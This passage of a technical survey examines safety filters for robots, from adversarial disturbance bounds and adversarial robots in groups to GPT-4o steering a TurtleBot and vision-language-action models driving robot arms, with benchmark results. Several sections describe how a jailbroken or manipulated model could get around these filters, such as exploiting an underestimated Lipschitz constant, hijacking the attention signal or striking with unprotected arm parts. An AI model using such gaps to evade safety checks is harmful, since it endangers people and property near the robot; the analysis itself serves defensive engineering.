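These guarantees assume that the disturbances are independent and come from the same distribution as the data. An opponent can choose disturbances that are not independent but still appear to come from that distribution.

In the corridor, a push of more than 8.4 cm towards the left wall comes about once in 380 steps. When pushes are random, most of the large ones come when the robot is far enough from that wall to absorb them. An opponent can save the large push until the robot is as close to the wall as the filter allows. Over a day, the opponent could deliver exactly the same collection of pushes as the random noise and still force the robot out whenever it came that close, so a histogram of the recorded pushes would not reveal the opponent.

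The 0.26% is therefore the fraction of random pushes that are large enough, not the chance that an attack succeeds. More data would improve the estimate of that fraction but would not help against the opponent. A guarantee against the opponent has to set a limit on what it can do and hold for any timing it chooses within that limit.

### How much effort failure would take

One option is to limit the size of the disturbance at each moment, but this can be far too pessimistic about short, violent disturbances. If the car's brakes might fail completely for a fraction of a second, the limit has to allow complete failure. Because it doesn't restrict how long the failure lasts, it also allows the brakes to fail permanently, and no moving car is safe if that can happen.

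*LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) limits the opponent's total effort instead. LEAP stands for least-effort adversarial potential. For each state x, J(x) is the smallest total disturbance that could cause a failure while the machine follows a fixed fallback policy. The opponent may apply this disturbance all at once or a little at a time.

For the car, let the fallback be full braking at a = 5 m/s² and measure effort as lost braking multiplied by time. The cheapest attack comes immediately, while the car is fastest, and

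J = √(2aD) − v.

At 50 m and 20 m/s, J is 2.36 m/s. A complete brake failure lasting 0.4 seconds is a disturbance of 5 × 0.4 = 2 m/s, which is less than J, so the car still stops in time. If the brakes fail for more than half a second, the car can't stop in time.

The simplest filter passes the nominal command while J(x) is above a chosen budget B, and switches to the fallback otherwise. Suppose the machine starts with J ≥ B and later fails. There must have been a last moment when J equaled B, and the fallback was in control from then on. By the definition of J, the opponent must have used at least B after that moment, which the budget does not allow.

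The theorem limits the opponent's total effort over the whole operation, but its proof only uses the effort during that final stretch under the fallback. With this filter, the budget in effect resets every time J rises back above B. This makes the limit more practical, since even a light breeze would eventually use up any budget that didn't reset. Another version in the paper keeps a running total of the opponent's effort and lets J shrink as that total grows. It needs no switching, but its budget does not reset.

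In practice J is also learned. The researchers penalize an adversary for every push and train it to cause a failure with the smallest total penalty. If it misses an attack with a smaller penalty, the estimate of J is too high and the filter is too permissive, which is the same problem as with the trained opponent above. According to So and colleagues, the guarantees do not automatically extend to the learned version.

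LEAP-CBF still did better than the alternatives in experiments. In one simulation, a robot had to cross a crowd of five faster agents that sometimes lunged at it. With filters that set a small limit on the disturbance at each moment, the robot collided too often, and with a large limit it often failed to get across. LEAP-CBF gave a better combination of safety and progress than these filters did at any limit the researchers tried. It also did best when a real Go2 had to avoid a small drone that kept turning towards it.

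### Adversaries inside a group

In a group of robots, the disturbance may come from one of the robots. *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2021) describes the safety of the whole group with one barrier function, h. Each robot's command adds a term to ḣ, the rate of change of h. The other robots assume that each adversarial robot will use the command that lowers ḣ the most within its physical limits. They choose their own commands so that the total still satisfies the barrier condition, whatever the adversaries do within those limits. Further margins account for other disturbances and unsynchronized clocks.

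In simulation, this method kept the normal robots safe when two of five robots were adversaries and when four of eight were. The adversaries were slower than their targets in both simulations, with half their top speed in the first. When the researchers removed the margins for sampling and disturbances in the first simulation, the normal robots violated their safety limits.

The theorem applies as long as a suitable command exists, and sometimes none does. Usevitch and Panagou give two examples, a robot surrounded by adversaries and a robot pinned against an obstacle. Determining in advance which starting positions avoid such situations remains an open problem for general nonlinear systems.

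They also assume that the normal robots know which robots are adversarial. This matters because each normal robot relies on the commands that the other normal robots report. Suppose two robots may approach each other at no more than 1 m/s. If one reports that it is standing still, the other may move forward at 1 m/s. If the first robot is lying and moves toward the other at 2 m/s, they approach at 3 m/s, three times the limit, even though the honest robot's filter has worked correctly. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) extends the theory to a broader class of safety rules, but still takes the division into normal and adversarial robots as given.

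*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) avoids this assumption by having each uncrewed boat plan for the worst move that every other vessel could make. The boats don't need to identify adversaries, but they have to leave more room around every vessel, including those that would have cooperated.

*Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) considers robots that don't know which of the others are adversarial. Each robot adjusts its trust in the others according to how they move, and lets the ones it trusts more approach faster. In one simulation, an adversary slowed down near its target because of how its controller worked, so the target trusted it more and temporarily relaxed its own filter. An adversary that knew the rule could slow down on purpose to get the same effect.

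## A wheeled robot steered directly by a language model

When engineers connect a language model to a robot, the model usually sets goals and conventional software turns them into motion. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) instead had OpenAI's GPT-4o directly set the speed and turning rate of a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, while a safety filter checked its commands. The filter relied on a recording of 600 time steps of driving rather than on equations for the robot's motion. The racing filter, by comparison, needed weeks of simulated driving.

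They adapted a filter that Selim, Alanwar and colleagues had built for a program that learns by trial and error (*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, 2022).

### Always having a way to stop

In each round, a short prompt gives GPT-4o the robot's position and heading, the distance to the goal, and readings from a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The model outputs a plan of three steps, each with a speed and a turning rate.

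For each step, the filter computes a reachable set, which should contain every state the robot could be in at that time. If none of these sets touches an obstacle, the robot carries out the first command and the model makes a new plan. If a set touches an obstacle, the filter uses gradient descent to adjust the commands little by little, moving the sets away from the obstacle. If the filter doesn't find a safe plan in time, the robot continues with the previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

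The proof is an induction over plans. The robot starts in a safe state and can stay there. Suppose it now has a verified plan that ends with the robot standing still. If the filter verifies a new plan, that plan replaces the old one. Otherwise the old plan is still valid, because its reachable sets already allowed for all the noise and the obstacles have not moved. The robot therefore always has a verified plan for stopping. The safe set consists of the states from which the robot has such a plan, so there is no barrier function h.

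### Zonotopes

The filter represents reachable sets as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_m, called generators. It contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_m g_m, with each β between −1 and 1.

On a line, a zonotope is an interval. In a plane, two generators give a parallelogram, and more generators give a polygon that looks the same when rotated 180 degrees.

These shapes make the calculation fast. To apply a linear model to a zonotope, the computer multiplies the centre and each generator by the model's matrix. To add a noise zonotope, it adds the two centres and joins the two lists of generators. Both operations are exact, although the list of generators gets longer at every step. Obstacles are constrained zonotopes, whose β values must also satisfy some linear equations. These can represent any bounded convex shape with flat sides.

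### From a recording to a reachable set

The reachability calculation comes from *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2020). It fits a linear model to the recording, measures the model's error, and widens the predicted set to allow for it. The difficult part is allowing for the error between the recorded points, where nobody has measured it.

The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the robot's next state can change per unit of change in its present state and command. The covering radius δ is the largest distance from any possible state and command to the nearest recorded pair. The robot's next state from an unrecorded pair can therefore differ from its next state from the nearest recorded pair by at most Lδ.

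Suppose a robot drives along a line in one-second steps and stops after each one. The recording covers commands of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m/s, so no command in this range is more than δ = 0.05 m/s from a recorded one. The fitted model predicts that a command of 0.3 m/s moves the robot 30 cm, and that other speeds move it proportionally. The recorded distances differ from these predictions by at most 1 cm, and noise adds or removes up to 0.5 cm per step. With L = 1.2, changing the command by 0.1 m/s changes the distance by at most 12 cm. The set then widens as follows in a single step.

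| Source of uncertainty | Widening in each direction (cm) |
|---|---|
| Misfit at the recorded commands | 1.0 |
| Noise in the recording | 0.5 |
| Gaps between recorded commands, Lδ | 6.0 |
| Noise in the coming step | 0.5 |
| Total | 8.0 |

A command of 0.3 m/s therefore moves the robot 30 ± 8 cm in one step. After two steps it has moved 60 ± 16 cm, and after three, 90 ± 24 cm.

Most of the widening comes from the gaps between recorded commands. If the commands were four times closer together, Lδ would fall to 1.5 cm and the total after three steps would fall to ±10.5 cm. The motion of a robot that also turns depends on its heading, speed and turning rate, even if its position makes no difference, so 600 samples spread evenly over these three variables would include only about eight values of each.

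Suppose a box 40 cm deep is in the robot's path, with its front 110 cm away. The third set extends to 114 cm, so it overlaps the box. The filter detects this by solving a linear program for v, the factor by which both shapes must be scaled about their centres to just touch. Here 90 + 24v = 130 − 20v, so v = 0.91, and any value up to 1 means an overlap. The filter can also calculate how v changes with each command, which gives the direction for gradient descent. Lowering all three speeds to 0.28 m/s moves the centre to 84 cm and raises v to 1.05. The robot then travels at most 108 cm, so the plan passes.

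The search can miss a safe plan that exists. In that case the robot stops unnecessarily, but it remains safe.

### What the tests found

Hafez and colleagues tested the TurtleBot3 only in simulation, among block-shaped obstacles and in a furnished house. They also ran the method on a real robot, a small car called a JetRacer, with five-step plans. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked the car's position and orientation as it drove to its target without hitting any of several boxes.

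The paper reports no collisions when the filter was used, but it does not give the number of runs for either robot. Its results therefore show that the method can work, but not how often it fails.

The filter took 0.04 seconds for a three-step plan with three obstacles, and 0.22 seconds for a ten-step plan with five. The language model was the bottleneck, because OpenAI's usage limits allowed at most about 1.5 plans per second. GPT-4o also failed to produce a usable plan with some wordings of the prompt.

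Hafez and colleagues compared their reachability filter with one that looks only a single step ahead. With GPT-4o in control, the one-step filter had to keep the robot 0.5 m from obstacles, and the robot still collided in some cases. With the reachability filter, the robot could come within 0.1 m. Part of this advantage may come from lower speed. The reachability filter limited the first command of each plan to 0.1 m/s, and the robot carries out only that command before it gets a new plan, so it would have moved very slowly whenever the filter was active.

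GPT-4o was prompted to choose speeds between 0.1 and 0.5 m/s because it otherwise tended to answer with zero. This left stopping the robot to the filter.

Selim and colleagues give more detailed results for the original filter, also on a simulated TurtleBot. Their learning program had to steer the robot to random goals among random obstacles within a time limit.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Collided |
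|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 48% |
| SAILR (one step ahead) | 48% | 7.3% |
| SECAS (learned safety signal) | 53% | 0% |
| RTS (chooses from a family of plans) | 52% | 0% |
| Reachability filter | 57% | 0% |

The reachability filter was one of three that prevented every collision. Its advantage over the other two was that it interfered less with the task, but the robot still failed to reach its goal in 43% of the trials. In a harder test, a six-rotor drone had to fly through checkpoints in wind. It collided in 63% of the trials without a filter, in 2% to 14% with the other filters, and in none with the reachability filter. These percentages are again given without the number of trials.

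### Should a language model choose the speed?

Later work has mostly given the language model a less direct role. Du and Chan recommend systems in which the model adjusts targets and limits but never replaces the low-level controller. They base this on what engineers can currently prove, not on a fundamental limit of language models. They also note that text-only models rarely move hardware on their own. *SanDRA* uses reachability analysis to make a language model's driving decisions safe.

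One reason for caution is that language models can plan badly. According to *Collision- and Reachability-Aware Multi-Robot Control with Grounded LLM Planners* (2025), even strong models of that time often sent robots to places they could not reach or made them collide with each other. Newer models may do better, but a safety proof should not assume that they do.

Another reason is that the model may not answer. Du and Chan treat a failed call to the model like a lost network message, so the system keeps the last value it received. That is reasonable for a target temperature but dangerous for a speed, because the robot would keep driving along an unchecked path. The TurtleBot should instead finish its last verified plan, which ends in a stop.

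### The distance at which checking begins

Selim and colleagues check every plan. Hafez and colleagues check a plan only when the robot is within a set distance d of an obstacle, but their theorem assumes that the filter checks every plan. Their guarantee therefore holds only if d is large enough that skipping the check is harmless.

Suppose the robot is moving at 0.5 m/s, the highest speed the prompt allows, and is just outside d when a plan arrives. It carries out this plan unchecked and, at 1.5 plans per second, travels 33 cm before the next one arrives. Selim and colleagues' TurtleBot, which was slower, needed 0.6 seconds to stop. If this robot also needs 0.6 seconds and decelerates at a constant rate, it travels another 15 cm while braking. So d has to be at least 48 cm plus the width of the reachable set.

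If d is smaller, the first plan that the filter checks may be unsafe and impossible to repair. The robot would then have no earlier verified plan to fall back on, because the filter was not checking before then, and braking immediately might be too late.

### Stopping, seeing and moving obstacles

The induction also requires each verified plan to end with the robot at rest. Selim and colleagues' robot needed six steps to stop. They planned eight steps ahead, and their algorithm rejected any plan that did not end in a stop. Hafez and colleagues planned three steps ahead, and the final test in their published algorithm checks only for obstacles. They state in their proof that the plan enforces a stop, so an engineer who uses their method should add a test that it does.

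Momentum is a related problem because the robot's state in this study includes position and heading but not speed. The model therefore predicts the same motion for a zero command whether the robot is standing still or moving at 0.5 m/s. The noise bound has to cover any distance the robot coasts, which may work for a light, slow robot but not for a heavy one.

The theorem assumes that the robot instantly senses every obstacle. In the simulations, the lidar took one reading every five degrees, and in the house it covered only the 90 degrees ahead. Neighbouring beams are about 17 cm apart at a distance of two metres, so if the filter relies on these readings, it can miss a chair leg between them. The robot can also turn towards an obstacle that was outside its view.

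The safety guarantee also requires obstacles to stay still. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost a metre between one plan and the next, so a path that was clear when the filter checked it may now lead straight into them. Other methods can predict where moving obstacles might go, but they rely on their own assumptions about how people behave.

As with discrete-time barriers, the guarantee does not cover the time between steps. It also requires noise that stays within its stated bound and accurate estimates of the robot's position. Ten motion-capture cameras located the JetRacer accurately, but a delivery robot on a pavement has no such system.

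### A Lipschitz constant that is too small

When there are no equations for the robot, L is unknown, so the filter estimates it from the recording. Alanwar and colleagues suggest using the steepest slope between any two recorded points. Apart from noise, this estimate cannot exceed the true L, and it is too small whenever the recording misses the place where the robot's behaviour changes fastest.

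In the example with the robot on a line, suppose the motor surges at commands near 0.34 m/s and moves the robot 46 cm instead of 34. The robot behaves normally at the recorded commands of 0.3 and 0.4 m/s, so the surge doesn't appear in the recording. The filter predicts a reachable set of 26 to 42 cm, and the robot ends up outside it. With the correct L, which is at least 4, the set would have extended from 12 to 56 cm. That would be safe, but so wide that the robot could hardly move near an obstacle.

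The covering radius δ is hard to estimate as well. The suggested estimate is the largest distance from any recorded point to its nearest recorded neighbour. This works if the data are evenly spread. But successive points in a recording of continuous driving are close together, so the estimate can be small even if the robot never tried large parts of its range.

The published methods also differ by a factor of two in how far they widen the set. Alanwar and colleagues widen it by Lδ in each direction. The later journal version, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021), widens it by Lδ/2, although its proof still allows a difference of up to Lδ. Both robot filters use the smaller value. Lδ/2 is enough if δ is the gap between neighbouring samples and there is only one variable. With three variables on an even grid, it is not enough, because the middle of a cell is 0.87 of a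 gap from the nearest sample.

In practice the error may rarely matter. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, Alanwar and colleagues left out the Lδ term, and the computed set still contained the region predicted by the reactor's equations. But a safety proof needs the term, and 600 recorded steps do not establish its size. A newer method, from *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (2026), produces tighter sets by fitting a linear model with extra variables, and has been tested on a real vehicle. It still relies on a covering radius to extend the measured errors to unrecorded states.

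### A jailbroken model and a slippery floor

Someone might jailbreak the language model, that is, trick it into ignoring its instructions. Hafez and colleagues cite research in which small malicious changes to prompts or images reduced the performance of such robots by 19% to 29%. The proof still holds because, as with barrier functions, it doesn't depend on who chose the commands or why. If the model's command would drive the robot into a wall, the filter changes the plan or stops the robot. But the attacker can still send the robot to the wrong room or leave it blocking a doorway.

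This holds only if the assumptions are true. If L is too small, an attacker who knew about the surge could deliberately command 0.34 m/s near an obstacle.

A newer method, presented in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives up part of this protection but requires neither a Lipschitz constant nor a noise bound. It fits a model to some of the recorded runs and measures the model's prediction errors on others. With at least 59 of these other runs, one can say with 95% confidence that the sets will contain at least 95% of new runs from start to finish.

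The new runs must resemble the recorded ones, however, and a language model may give quite different commands from the random ones used for recording. Huang and colleagues tested such a change on a simulated linear system by starting it at the corners of its allowed range and holding the command at its limit. Their sets still contained practically every run. A simpler method drew boxes around the recorded states, and the share of runs inside them fell from 97.7% to 11.3%. Their sets do well because, in a linear system, the controller affects the prediction error only through errors in the fitted model. For a nonlinear robot, their theorem covers only runs from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the guarantee may no longer hold if a jailbreak changes the commands.

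A slippery floor is a problem for all of these methods because it changes how the robot responds to commands. Suppose the robot on the line slides an extra 10 cm in each step. The filter approved three steps at 0.28 m/s because the robot would travel at most 108 cm, but it now travels 114 cm and hits the box. Selim and colleagues state that their theorem holds only if the recorded data represent the robot's dynamics at the time of use, so they recorded the drone's data in wind.

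An engineer can do the same for the robot by recording on both dry and wet floors. The misfit then grows and the sets widen to cover both, so the robot must stay further from obstacles everywhere. The alternative is to keep updating the model. Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar (2025), in *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares*, maintain a set of possible models and revise it after every step, giving old data less and less weight. With a typical setting, a measurement loses half its weight after about 14 steps. Their guarantee requires a known limit on how much the robot's dynamics can change in one step. Gradual tyre wear might stay within that limit, but driving from dry tiles onto a puddle probably would not.

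## Robot arms driven by vision-language-action models

The TurtleBot's filter only had to keep a small robot away from obstacles on a flat floor. A robot arm that takes commands from a vision-language-action model (VLA) and works among household objects is harder to keep safe, because it moves in three dimensions and has to touch some objects while avoiding others. The filter usually has to find both kinds of object in camera images.

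*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem called SafeLIBERO. It adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from an older benchmark, LIBERO, such as putting a bowl on top of a cabinet. At Level I the obstacle stands near the object the robot must pick up, and at Level II it blocks the robot's path. Each task has one scenario per level, and each of the 32 scenarios has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. Most of the tests use Physical Intelligence's π0.5 as the VLA. Without a filter, it completed the task in 57.8% of episodes but avoided collisions in only 17.1%, so it often completed the task but hit an obstacle along the way.

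### How AEGIS builds a barrier from a picture

Hu and colleagues' filter, AEGIS, has to turn camera images into a function h before it can correct anything. It works as follows.

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the robot's way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector searches the image for that name and draws a box around the best match.
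3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the pixels in the box into points in space. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, to remove stray measurements, and keeps the largest cluster of the rest.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points. A second ellipsoid, with half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 cm, encloses the gripper and moves with it.
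5. Twenty times a second, a CBF filter corrects the VLA's motion to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

The value of h is the distance between the obstacle's ellipsoid and a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid on the side facing the obstacle. It is negative if the obstacle reaches through the plane. While h is at least zero, the plane separates the two ellipsoids. The filter can tilt the plane as the gripper moves, which avoids needless corrections when a different plane would leave more room.

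The filter picks the motion closest to the VLA's that satisfies ḣ ≥ −10h, where h is the gap to the obstacle in metres. In the simulation, a command of 1 moves the gripper at 0.2 m/s, so a command u aimed straight at the obstacle gives ḣ = −0.2u, and the condition becomes u ≤ 50h. The filter allows full speed until the gap is 2 cm, and half speed at 1 cm. If the arm moves exactly as commanded, the gap shrinks by at most half in each 0.05-second time step, so it never reaches zero. The filter's calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

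### What the theorem requires

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. In the benchmark, though, AEGIS avoided collisions in only 68.9% of episodes, or 77.9% when the gripper could move but not turn. That is about four times the rate without the filter. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5% in the full version, partly because avoiding collisions kept obstacles from falling over and hiding the object the robot needed.

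The theorem is correct, but the procedure does not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because its third step discards a fifth of the measured points and the ellipsoid only has to enclose the rest. For a slim upright cylinder 30 cm tall, with points spread evenly over it, this cuts about 3 cm off each end. The smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points bulges enough to cover most of what was cut, but the rims at both ends stick out. A mug's handle may be even less well covered.

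Small errors like these matter because the filter brakes so late. If the real obstacle extends 2 cm beyond its ellipsoid, the gripper's ellipsoid can reach the obstacle at full speed, leaving only the gap between the gripper and its own ellipsoid as a margin.

AEGIS also guards against collisions between only one obstacle and one part of the robot. It has no ellipsoids for the other objects on the table, or for the wrist, forearm, elbow or anything in the gripper. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to errors in identifying, locating and measuring the obstacle, and to the unprotected parts of the arm.

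These omissions would matter more with a hostile controller. The barrier condition holds for every command, but a compromised VLA could sweep a glass off the table with the robot's elbow without violating it. The benchmark gives little evidence about such attacks, because π0.5 was trained to do the tasks rather than to cause damage.

### Poisson's equation and the whole arm

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and do not ask a vision-language model to choose an obstacle. Their filter divides the workspace into small cells and marks the occupied ones. It then computes h over the free space by solving Poisson's equation,

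∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface,

where f is a negative function that the designer chooses. In one dimension this is easy to solve by hand. For a corridor with walls at x = 0 and x = 1, and f = −2, the solution is h = x(1 − x). It is zero at the walls, 0.09 at a tenth of the way across and 0.25 in the middle. In three dimensions a computer solves the equation on a grid, and the negative f again makes h positive throughout the free space. The result, called a Poisson safety function, is a single smooth barrier for any number of obstacles of any shape.

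The filter commands the speeds v of the arm's seven joints. It places sample points all over the arm's surface, and each point moves with velocity Jv, where the matrix J describes how turning each joint moves that point. The barrier condition at the point is

∇h · Jv + ∂h/∂t ≥ −αh,

where ∇h is the slope of h in each direction and ∂h/∂t accounts for moving obstacles. This is linear in v, so one quadratic program can enforce it at hundreds of points. To protect the surface between them, the software enlarges every obstacle. If no part of the surface is more than 2 cm from a sample point, for example, enlarging the obstacles by 2 cm is enough.

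When the gripper picks up an object, the software adds sample points around it. The proof then covers the object too, as long as it stays inside the volume the points enclose and this volume starts clear of obstacles. The second condition fails at every pick-up, because the object is resting on something. The barrier condition pushes the object away from the surface, but the guarantee begins only once the volume is clear.

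Smaller grid cells give more precision but take longer to update, which limits precision in real time. For a workspace 2.4 m wide, one complete update took 262 ms with 1 cm cells and 6.5 ms with 3 cm cells. The hardware version uses 3 cm cells everywhere plus 1 cm cells in a half-metre cube around the task, and each update takes 8.5 ms. At each point it uses the larger of the two values of h. This is safe because each value is positive only in free space. It is necessary because the fine solution is artificially zero at the edge of its cube.

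Wilkinson and colleagues tested AEGIS, the unfiltered π0.5 and their own filter under the same protocol on all of SafeLIBERO. They gave AEGIS the correct name of the obstacle in every episode.

| Filter | Avoided collisions | Completed the task | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held objects unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
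| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, mostly because it protected held objects. But the robot completed fewer tasks with VLPSA, so the share of episodes that were both safe and successful was about the same. In tasks that vary which object to pick up, success fell to 39.0%, from 49.5% without a filter. In some failures, the VLA kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

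The guarantee requires a map that never underestimates an obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues promise to characterise the filter's sensitivity to this assumption but report no figures. Agarwal (2026) measured this sensitivity in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, for a filter that uses the same kind of barrier as AEGIS. Shifting the obstacle's ellipsoid by 2.5 cm preserved 92% of the reduction in collisions, and a 5 cm shift preserved 73%. The camera-based fit had a median error of 2.1 cm.

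Wilkinson and colleagues also ran VLPSA on a real Franka arm with two lidars and two stereo cameras. They had trained π0.5 to put a banana in a bowl, using 430 demonstrations without obstacles. In a cluttered scene, the policy completed the task with and without the filter, but it hit several objects without the filter and none with it. In a longer trial, the robot completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. These tests were demonstrations, with no count of successes and failures over many trials. The value of h stayed positive throughout, but the filter computes h from its own map, so a positive value does not show that the map was correct.

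The software also deletes measurements close to the arm from the map, since the filter would otherwise treat the arm as an obstacle. It erases the banana and the bowl so that the robot can touch them. If the detector drew the box for either object around a glass, the filter would no longer keep the arm from hitting the glass.

### Correcting a whole chunk of actions

VLAs are too slow to compute every motion separately. π0.5 therefore outputs a chunk of actions, typically ten, and the robot carries them out before it gets new ones. AEGIS filters each action when it is due, and changing one can make the later ones wrong. Suppose a chunk moves the gripper 1 cm to the right nine times and then closes it. If the filter blocks three of the moves, the gripper closes 3 cm short of the object. VLPSA reduces this problem by treating the chunk as a path to follow, so the arm can catch up after a correction.

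English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, intervene earlier, while π0.5 is still generating the chunk. The model uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them into actions over ten rounds. After each round, the method adds up the planned motions to predict the gripper's position after every action. It then checks that

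B_j ≥ (1 − γ)B_(j−1),

where B_j is the predicted clearance after action j, minus a 1 cm margin. With γ = 0.9, each action must preserve at least a tenth of the remaining clearance. If the chunk fails the check, an optimiser looks for the smallest change that fixes it, and π0.5 continues refining from the corrected version. The later actions can then adapt to the detour.

English and colleagues report 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success for their method, against 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS, but the test setups differed. The AEGIS figures match the published results for a gripper that cannot turn. AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras, while the new method received their positions from the simulator. The time limits must also have differed, because Hu and colleagues stopped most tasks after 300 steps, while English and colleagues report an average of 484 steps for one of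 these tasks. Some of the gain in task success may come from the extra time.

The new method had collisions in 17% of episodes even with exact obstacle positions. It models obstacles as spheres and protects only the gripper. It also checks each chunk of actions before execution, so it would not react to something that moved during the half-second the chunk takes to run.

### Obstacles that move

AEGIS measures the obstacle once, at the start of an episode. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks all the movable objects and treats every one as an obstacle except the one the robot is supposed to touch. It identifies that object from the VLA's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of the image affects the output. In π0.5, one attention head, a small component of the model, reliably concentrates on the object the arm is heading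 for. Extracting this signal takes less than a millisecond.

Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves for a second and a half. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, their filter had collisions in 27% of these episodes. The comparison filter, a stand-in for AEGIS, was given the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it, and had collisions in 71%. With stationary obstacles, the stand-in had collisions in 21% of episodes and Park and colleagues' filter in 27%. They describe their barrier as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

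The design also makes the safety filter less independent of the controller than usual, because the untrusted VLA's attention determines which object the filter ignores. If the attention settles on the wrong object, the filter stops treating it as an obstacle. When no object stands out, the filter treats all of them as obstacles. This helps when the policy is uncertain, but not when someone has manipulated it to attend strongly to the wrong object.

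Agarwal keeps AEGIS's barrier but covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. The filter tracks the obstacle using optical flow, which estimates motion from how patches of the image shift between frames. Agarwal compared the filter with AEGIS on the same episodes, both on the original benchmark and in six new conditions. The obstacle moved at 5 cm/s in five of the new conditions and stayed still in the sixth.

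| Filter | Avoided collisions, original | Safe and successful, original | Avoided collisions, new | Safe and successful, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 15.1% | 34.4% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 69.3% | 49.8% | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Five ellipsoids with tracking | 73.0% | 51.7% | 72.7% | 50.4% |

In the new conditions, the five-ellipsoid filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS. Its rate of safe success was also higher, but that difference was not statistically significant. In tests on a small real arm, a person moved the obstacle by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

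Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result, because the working filter breaks several assumptions of the proof. For example, the barrier condition leaves out the obstacle's speed. If the obstacle approaches at 5 cm/s, the true rate satisfies only ḣ ≥ −10h − 0.05. As with the truck's brakes, this lowers the bound on h, here from zero to −5 mm. The tracker updates every quarter of a second, so its position estimate can also lag by 12.5 mm. A buffer of 2 cm would cover both errors. But in one of the moving conditions the measured position error was almost 5 cm, and most of it remained even when the filter received the obstacle's true motion, so the larger problem was locating the obstacle in the first place.

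When the software detected the obstacle again and refitted the ellipsoid during an episode, the collision rate with stationary obstacles rose by almost nine percentage points because the estimated shape kept changing.

### Why a proved filter still collides

Agarwal's tests on the original benchmark separate two of the causes. They give these collision rates:

| Protected parts | Obstacle located by camera | Exact obstacle geometry |
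|---|---|---|
| Gripper only | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

Perfect perception lowers the collision rate by about ten percentage points, and protecting more of the arm lowers it by another six or seven. Naming the wrong object seems to be a smaller problem, since AEGIS still had collisions in 27% of episodes in Wilkinson and colleagues' tests, where it always received the right name. All of these errors are unintentional, and deliberately falsified sensor data could be much worse.

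The remaining 14.4% must have other causes. The elbow, the upper arm and held objects still have no ellipsoid. The arm may also move differently than the filter predicts. It has seven joints, one more than it needs to hold the gripper at a given position and angle, so the elbow can swing while the gripper follows its commands exactly. Agarwal's filter predicts the forearm's motion by assuming the smallest joint speeds that produce the commanded gripper motion, but the arm's own controller may use different ones.

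VLPSA avoids this ambiguity by commanding the joints directly, but its proof still assumes that they reach the commanded speeds. Wilkinson and colleagues found that contact can break this assumption. The simulator calculates contact using simplified shapes that sometimes extend beyond the visible objects. When the arm touches one of these invisible edges, the contact forces push it off course and can cause a real collision. They also attribute collisions to obstacles that no camera sees and objects that slip in the gripper.

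A filter also needs a rule for moments when no motion satisfies all its conditions. A common one is to add a slack variable, which lets the solution violate a condition by some amount in exchange for a penalty. If the slack is on the safety condition, that condition is no longer a hard constraint. Suppose the gripper is already at the edge of the safe set and the VLA commands 0.2 m/s towards the obstacle. The filter minimises (s − 0.2)² + 100s², where s is both the speed towards the obstacle and the size of the violation. The minimum is at s = 0.2/101, or about 2 mm/s, so the gripper slowly drives into the obstacle, and it would still do so, only more slowly, with a larger penalty.

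Wilkinson and colleagues relax the requirement to follow the VLA's path but keep safety as a hard constraint, so the arm makes less progress on its task when the two conflict. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm when it finds no solution, which is reasonable unless an obstacle is moving towards the arm. When Agarwal's filter finds no solution, it executes the VLA's original command and so offers no protection.

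The collisions that remain are milder. Agarwal uses the benchmark's original criterion, which counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves more than a millimetre. The median displacement was 14.8 cm without a filter and 3.3 cm in the collisions that remained with five ellipsoids.

### Corrections that lead the policy off course

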